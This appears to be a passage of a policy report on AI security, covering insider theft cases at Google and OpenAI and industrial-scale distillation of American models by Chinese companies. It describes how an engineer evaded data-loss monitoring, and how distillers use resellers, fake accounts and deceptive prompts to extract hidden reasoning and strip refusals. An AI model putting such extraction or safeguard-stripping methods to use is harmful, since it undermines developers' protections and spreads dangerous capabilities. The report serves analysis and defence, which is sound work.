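Strict security also slows the company that adopts it. If research runs a fifth slower, the company loses 2.4 months of its lead over a year. As a way of staying ahead, the security is worth having only if theft would otherwise bring competitors more than 2.4 months closer. RAND estimated neither the slowdown nor the damage from theft, so its scale can't settle the disagreement between its experts. Still, the calculation favours ISL2, which is only a small burden, and makes ISL5 hard to justify for anything that competitors are likely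 to find within a few months.

Secrecy might also hinder research more over time, if researchers who can't see each other's work repeat mistakes and miss connections. But the National Security Agency and the big defence contractors have done technical work in secret for decades.

Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) objects to secrecy on both safety and ethical grounds. Outsiders can't find flaws in a training method they have never seen, and compartmentalisation hides it from most of the company's own staff too. Outsiders also can't tell how fast a company is progressing. Davidson wants developers to publish data on their algorithmic progress so that others can judge whether AI that improves AI might cause progress to accelerate out of control.

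Developers can publish some of this without giving away their methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text during pretraining. He suggested that developers use such measurements to set limits, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the same kind of record for Anthropic, noting that "labs rarely share this kind of data". These records give competitors useful information about how much improvement is possible, but don't show how to achieve it.

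## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

The specialists who advised RAND on protecting know-how worried most about spying through people. Two American prosecutions of engineers at AI companies give some idea of what that looks like. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI computing systems. A jury convicted him, though a judge later threw out the espionage part of the verdict. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has not begun.

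### What Ding took from Google

Google trains and runs its models on chips it designs and on graphics chips from other companies. Making thousands of these chips work together as one machine takes special networking equipment and a lot of software to divide the work. Ding's files were about these chips and systems. They didn't contain model weights or training recipes, but they could help a company get more work out of each chip and so need fewer of them.

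According to the trial evidence recounted in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded the pages from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. While at Google, he also dealt secretly with two Chinese technology companies. He negotiated to become chief technology officer of the first, then founded and ran the second, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

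According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them, which helped him evade the software that monitors for confidential files leaving the network. The indictment also says that while he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem he was at work. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan.

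An egress limit wouldn't have helped, because 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, roughly 1/300,000 the size of the 2,000-gigabyte model file in the earlier example.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage verdict

American law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. Theft of trade secrets means taking a company's secrets for someone else's benefit, knowing that it will hurt the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one, or knew that it would. Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison, and each count of espionage up to 15.

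In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of both, on seven counts each. The case for a link to the Chinese state rested partly on his own statements. He stressed China's national AI policy in presentations to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, writing that he planned to help China have internationally competitive computing power.

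On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in the words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

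When Ding promised a city government more computing power for China, he may have wanted to serve the state, or he may have been telling a funder what it wanted to hear so he could get a grant. Nothing in the published evidence shows a Chinese agency directing him. The risk to Google is much the same either way, since a Chinese company that had Google's designs could share them with the state whenever the state asked.

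After the acquittal, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor that runs a start-up programme, on 19 October. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The January 2023 law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department didn't have to show that the theft was meant to benefit the Chinese government. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

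### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint that gives the government's account of what happened next. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and connected it to a USB port behind the television. People often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

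FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

Much of the evidence described since then concerns preparation. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that, according to prosecutors, he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, start it when someone spoke, listen live through a browser and encrypt the memory card. OpenAI has called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to plant more.

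Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets". Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that AI-generated transcripts of some recordings were sorted by date and content.

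The reported dates are hard to reconcile. If someone installed the device on 28 September, it can't have made the recordings from earlier that month, so those must have come from an earlier recorder, a phone or some other method. Some news reports say security footage from 5 October shows Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had already found it by then. A Reuters caption describes a man looking behind the television on that date, which would fit someone checking on a recorder he had left there, though a jury will have to decide whether the footage shows that.

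OpenAI has said it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data. The alleged recordings could still matter, because they may include executives discussing information that nobody had yet written down.

### The alleged Saudi contacts and the defence

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family often exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and he answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He reportedly also had contact with people at the Saudi communications ministry. CNBC described him as a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince as a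 fellow partner, though nobody has accused the prince of anything.

A court filing alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to work out which executives would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned about internal AI assistants for roughly this reason.

ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) gives the fullest account of the travel dispute. Prosecutors said the former OpenAI worker had been "mere days" from fleeing, because he held one-way tickets for himself and his family for 12 October to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. His wife and baby son left the day after his arrest, on a ticket that a Saudi military official had allegedly booked and paid for.

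Alfozan's lawyers say he always meant to come back from Saudi Arabia. They say he bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend about two months of paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. His interview for American citizenship was due in November.

His messages don't show whether he was only weighing a job offer or also planned to take company information with him. Prosecutors say he told the royal that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested, meaning until he fully owned them, but he could have written that in either case. As of mid-October, prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

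### How the case stands

At the first bail hearing, on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bond, whatever the amount, an offer the judge compared to a "blank check". He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan wouldn't return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

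Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on condition that he wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. Tse said there was "no spy story that we're talking about right now". Alfozan has to put up half of the $1 million bond himself, and three old friends guarantee the rest, as AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports.

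The judge's remark was about the evidence for spying he had seen so far, and he was deciding only whether Alfozan would turn up for trial. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they argued his reasons to flee were as strong as before. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says his client has followed every condition of his release.

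His trial will begin on 20 January 2027 before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. At a November hearing, Chhabria worried that the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). The two sides are also arguing over whether the defence may use Anthropic's Claude to review evidence.

| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI |
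|---|---|---|
| Material | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | Dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations (alleged) |
| Method | Uploads to a personal cloud account | A hidden recorder (alleged) |
| Foreign contacts | Two Chinese companies and a Shanghai talent programme | A Saudi royal and a government ministry (alleged) |
| Charges | Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | Intercepting conversations |
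| Position in early December 2026 | Theft conviction under appeal, acquitted of espionage | Not guilty plea, trial due in January |

When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the US attorney in San Francisco spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats. The single charge is much narrower. Prosecutors may have been cautious, or may have charged what they could prove quickly. Ding's case shows why they might wait. The verdict came nearly two years after his arrest, and even then the judge found the evidence of espionage insufficient.

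### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had lost internal information before, in early 2023, when a hacker got into its messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed new technology, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. Aschenbrenner, who was still at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to keep China from stealing its secrets.

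Five people told Reuters that other staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. AsiaOne published the Reuters investigation as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

Their main complaint was about a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have given some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined insider might find important details.

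Software companies often use a monorepo so that engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a problem everywhere at once. But a monorepo is nearly the opposite of compartmentalisation, which RAND recommends from its second security level up.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the models' weights nor critical details about them. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. A spokeswoman said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". In its reply, OpenAI didn't dispute that many employees could read code they didn't need. Reuters' sources are anonymous, and some describe practices that OpenAI has since changed.

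In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. That was more than a month before anyone found the recorder, so the bugging can't have been the reason. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to similar work in the spring.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, thinks commercial pressure explains the earlier neglect. He wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The August decision suggests they can, at least for a while, though it came nearly four years after the first warnings Reuters describes.

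### Counterintelligence hiring and the Nvidia affair

AI companies have started hiring people to catch spies. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs and puts most salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. The jobs may differ, since some current advertisements that mention counterintelligence are for investigators or for people who track hacking groups.

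AI companies have recruited several former senior American intelligence officials. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A former deputy director of the CIA and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA advise Anthropic. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

A *Financial Times* article, summarised by Constantin, described how AI companies' offices are changing. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps meeting rooms for visitors separate from private ones. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

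Part of the demand came from what *Fortune* called "China's AI espionage scandal" in a November 2026 headline. The phrase apparently refers to Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, and lost his job as chief executive. According to press reports, American officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her and that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage.

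It isn't clear that this was a theft of AI secrets. Nvidia's board is investigating and doesn't think company or national security secrets were compromised. Huang also had access to President Trump and senior officials, so political information may have been as valuable to Beijing as technical information.

The affair shows a weakness in programmes that watch ordinary employees. Eric O'Neill, who used to catch spies for the FBI, told *Fortune* that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and that by the time a security officer objects, the executive may be too attached to listen. He wants companies to give colleagues a way to step in and to train executives to recognise manipulation.

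### Vetting foreign-born researchers

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and some people want AI companies to vet researchers more strictly based on where they come from. They have two main worries. A foreign state may recruit a researcher with money, status or an appeal to patriotism, as the Saudi royal allegedly tried to do. It may also use threats, for example against a researcher's parents in China, where a 2017 law requires citizens to support the work of the intelligence services. Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, so a researcher who is loyal when hired could still become a risk later.

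But American AI depends on Chinese researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers at a leading AI conference, found that among the top researchers at American institutions in 2022, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. A developer that shut out Chinese researchers would lose a large share of its potential staff. Many would presumably join competitors, including some in China, and legally take their knowledge with them.

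In an earlier case, Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government held him under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

A more recent precedent is the "China Initiative" against economic espionage, which the Justice Department began in 2018. A number of its cases against academics involved undeclared ties to Chinese institutions, with no evidence of spying. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception that officials treated people with ties to China differently. Suspicion based on such ties is unfair. People who expect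 it are also less likely to report that a foreign official has approached them, and such reports are among the best warnings a security team can get.

Screening by nationality also has the problem that, as long as spies are rare, even a fairly good test mostly flags honest people. As an invented example, suppose that a company has 1,000 foreign-born researchers, one of whom is a spy, and that its screening catches a spy 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag about 50 innocent researchers, and the chance that any flagged person was the spy would be under 2%. The company could use such a test to decide whom to talk to again, but it would be a terrible basis for firing anyone.

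A check when Alfozan joined might not have found much, because he had a long American career, two well-known American universities on his CV and permanent residence. His alleged conversations with the royal continued after he was hired. In both cases, the men's conduct was a more useful sign than their background. Ding was secretly running a company in China, and Alfozan had a role at a Saudi investment firm. A rule requiring everyone to declare outside jobs and foreign business ties, with occasional checks, would apply equally to researchers born in the United States. American-born spies such as Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI held security clearances while they sold secrets to Moscow.

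Fake applicants are an easier problem, because careful identity checks can catch some of them without any judgement about nationality. Anthropic said in its filing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and that it expects this to continue.

Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) argued for tighter controls on what employees can access. If only the people on a project can open its files, the company depends less on having judged everyone else correctly. Such controls wouldn't have kept a recorder out of a conference room, though. That requires locked rooms and regular sweeps for bugs.

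The choice between these approaches becomes harder at the highest levels of security. Under RAND's top security level for know-how, only people cleared under one country's system have access. American employment law generally forbids companies to choose staff by national origin and restricts choosing them by citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer therefore could not adopt such a rule for all its sensitive work just because it feared spies. The government would have to require the rule, and would then share responsibility for the researchers the rule drove away.

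## Copying models through their outputs

Ding and Alfozan worked at the companies whose information they took or allegedly recorded. A competitor that uses distillation doesn't need an insider, because it trains its own model on answers the developer sells to customers.

In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In November, two congressional committees went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on distillation. The evidence that large-scale copying happens is fairly strong, but the evidence about how much Chinese progress depends on it is much weaker.

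### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It collects a large number of programming tasks, sends them to a stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the replies. It throws out the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model (the "student") to predict the rest one token at a time, much as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. With enough examples, the student starts to handle new tasks the way the teacher does.

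In the original distillation technique, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student model learned the probability the teacher model gave each possible answer, not just the answer it chose. Customers of commercial models don't get the information this requires. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies do today.

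The most useful replies include the teacher model's reasoning, because a student model trained on it can learn the method as well as the answer. Developers try to hide the full reasoning, but copiers try to get the model to reveal it. Copiers can also use the teacher without training the student to imitate it, for example to grade the student's attempts, write practice tasks or clean training data.

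Distillation uses modest amounts of text by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one takes around 4 billion tokens. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude by February 2026, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's whole dataset for the equivalent stage of training had 20 billion tokens.

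Egress limits and sealed hardware can't stop someone from copying a model through its outputs, because everything the copier needs is in the model's replies, including any hidden reasoning that deceptive prompts can extract.

### What a distilled copy has and lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can run it the same day, whereas a company that distils the model needs a decent model to start from, needs chips and engineers to train it, and gets an imperfect copy of the skills it asked about. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into open Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1 itself. Small distilled models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than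 the one it was distilled from could keep the same broad range of abilities.

One advantage of distillation over theft is that a distiller can return whenever the developer releases a better model, whereas a stolen file contains only the version that was taken. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from the old one, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

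Like stolen weights, a distilled model comes without most of the developer's safeguards, and a distiller can remove any refusals from the training examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own experiments, that distilling a frontier model can give the student dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If this is right, refusing dangerous questions is not enough to stop those abilities from spreading.

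### The September advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (called Zhipu in China) of distillation. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to take billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

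Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there need an intermediary. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that get around the geographic restrictions and make it hard to trace who sent a request. The companies also go through cloud providers and services that offer many developers' models in one place. When a developer blocks one route, the companies' systems switch to another. The companies keep costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

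The agencies recommend three countermeasures:

- Developers should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, such as a new account that immediately uses as much as it can.
- They should subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- They should compare notes with cloud companies and resellers, because each of them sees only part of a campaign.

The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known about the campaigns without ordering or paying for them. The agencies made a stronger claim about the companies, calling distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can copy a great deal and still get most of its model's ability from other work.

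Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September, among the models it supposedly copied to train R1 and V3. They may have meant later versions of V3, but they date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model came out. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself published for anyone to download. The main accusation could still be true, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what and when.

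### What the developers have counted

Most of the figures come from developers, because they can see the requests, and Anthropic has published the most. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Its September figures totaled about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
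|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.AI | None reported | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

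Some of the 190 million exchanges had purposes other than producing answers for a student model to learn from. Z.AI used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

While trying to copy an American model, the Chinese companies sent their customers' data to an American company, and the customers had no way of knowing. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage of one targeted person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user disclosed working login details for a Russian government database.

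A company can also get Claude's answers from other people's conversations with it. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of such conversations from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect what customers sent and received.

OpenAI and Google have given less detail. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI also said that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Lawfare compared that number with Anthropic's 16 million.

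### How much Chinese progress rests on copying

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. They found that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The committees had mainly investigated why American companies use Chinese models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those companies aren't in a position to know how Chinese developers trained the models.

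*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees based their wider findings on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. They also consulted American developers. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly backed the investigation behind the September advisory. The developers' disclosures, the advisory and the House report may therefore rest partly on the same evidence from the same few companies, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. The classified briefings might contain better evidence, but outsiders can't judge that.

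Epoch AI used public data to estimate how much compute distillation saves, though it calls its evidence patchy. On one mathematics test, distilling R1 saved the student model several orders of magnitude of compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI guessed that across a broad range of skills, distillation might save several times the compute, though probably not ten times. That would probably not close the gap with Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be at a disadvantage of two and a half to one.

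The sceptics emphasise a later stage of training, in which the model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that the big gains come from this stage and that distilled examples mainly give the student a head start. DeepSeek's R1 paper supports this. One version trained without any such examples could still reason, although it was less efficient and somewhat odd. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. He thinks that Chinese companies copy because it is cheaper, and that they could pay human experts to write examples if they lost access to Claude and GPT.

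Lambert came to a similar view in February. He thought MiniMax had collected enough data to be useful, that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible, and that distillation wasn't crucial to these companies' capabilities. But DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks in July, so his point about DeepSeek no longer holds.

Beren's argument also has a weak point. He says the main difficulty in the later stage is building enough varied practice environments that the model can't cheat, but Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments. A company that does this depends on an American model, but it is using the model for engineering work rather than copying it, so it could switch to a Chinese coding assistant once one was good enough.

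Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the most disputed case. It came first on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The Information quoted Arena's chief executive as saying that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distilling. The ranking alone doesn't rule out distillation, since a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was at one point better than the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

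K3's design is better evidence of original research. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that the model lacks the usual explicit signals marking each word's position in a text. As far as he knows, it is the first model near the frontier to drop them completely. Moonshot took the idea from its own earlier work and couldn't have learned it from Claude's answers. That doesn't rule out copying at other stages. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. In its September report, however, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus and mentions an attempt on Fable only in Z.AI's case, so the accusers' accounts differ on which Claude model K3 learned from.

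In April, a White House memorandum said distilled models don't match the original and only seem to on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public and has seen no attempts to distil it. If the comparison is right, Z.AI reached that level by learning from weaker models and doing the rest itself, which counts against the committees' finding, although they meant the example as a warning.

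Outsiders can't yet settle the question by examining the models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test for traces of a teacher model in a student model, and applies it to questions such as whether Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from Claude, OpenAI's models or R1. The validation assumed a single teacher and a single final round of training, but real models may have several teachers, some of which learned from each other. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Chinese academics have also found signs that Chinese models learned from Western ones. These signs support the claim that copying happens but don't measure how much it matters.

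A company that mostly copies other companies' models should need fewer experiments and be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. Epoch AI found this pattern in MiniMax's spending but not in Z.AI's.

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money, especially on coding and on agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The committees' finding goes further than the public evidence supports, because it also requires that these developers couldn't have made similar progress without distillation. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Chinese models used to trail American ones by six to nine months, and K3 cut the gap to perhaps three to five. The best test would be to cut off the developers' access to American models. If American defences start to do that and the gap stays the same, Beren will have been right.

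### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry first answered the accusations in July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It pointed out that Chinese models now come out very soon after American ones, and that some are among the best in the world. The short interval is weak evidence that Chinese companies developed these models independently, because MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model.

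The ministry repeated its denial after the September advisory and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry also defended distillation as a neutral and common practice. This defence is compatible with the denial, but there would have been little reason to offer it if nobody had distilled the models.

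Beijing is right that American companies distil Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines did the initial training of its Inkling model independently, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage, in which the model learns from example answers. But Moonshot had published K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines could use it legally and didn't need false accounts.

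### Is it espionage?

Developers have long banned customers from using a model's answers to build competing products. Lambert recalls that academics and small American companies used to worry about breaking this rule, but that nobody took action against them. If distillation is treated as a breach of contract, Chinese companies are doing the same thing on a much larger scale, and the remedy is to close their accounts or sue. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

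Some American technology companies are also wary of the word "theft". On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary ways of building models with taking data without permission. These companies have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to many developers and the others use or distribute open models. Meta drew attention to its own use of distillation when it released an open model in August.

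The agencies' own claims don't easily support the accusation of espionage. As Ding's case showed, economic espionage depends on what the thief intended or knew, and the Chinese government's "awareness" doesn't establish either. Answers that a developer sells to millions of people are also hardly secret, though the hidden reasoning comes closer because developers take steps to conceal it.

But the methods go beyond breaking terms of use. Anthropic says the resellers use stolen credit cards, false identities and access codes belonging to real companies, which are offences whatever the buyer does with the answers. Distillation can also be a national security problem without being espionage. If a distilled model helps a Chinese agency break into foreign networks, the harm to the victims is much the same whether its developer broke a law or a contract.

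### What the defences cost ordinary users

A distiller's requests can look much like anyone else's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six requests per account per day. Even at its peak, Alibaba averaged fewer than 900 requests a day from each account, a rate that a programmer running several AI agents might match. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts or restrict all users.

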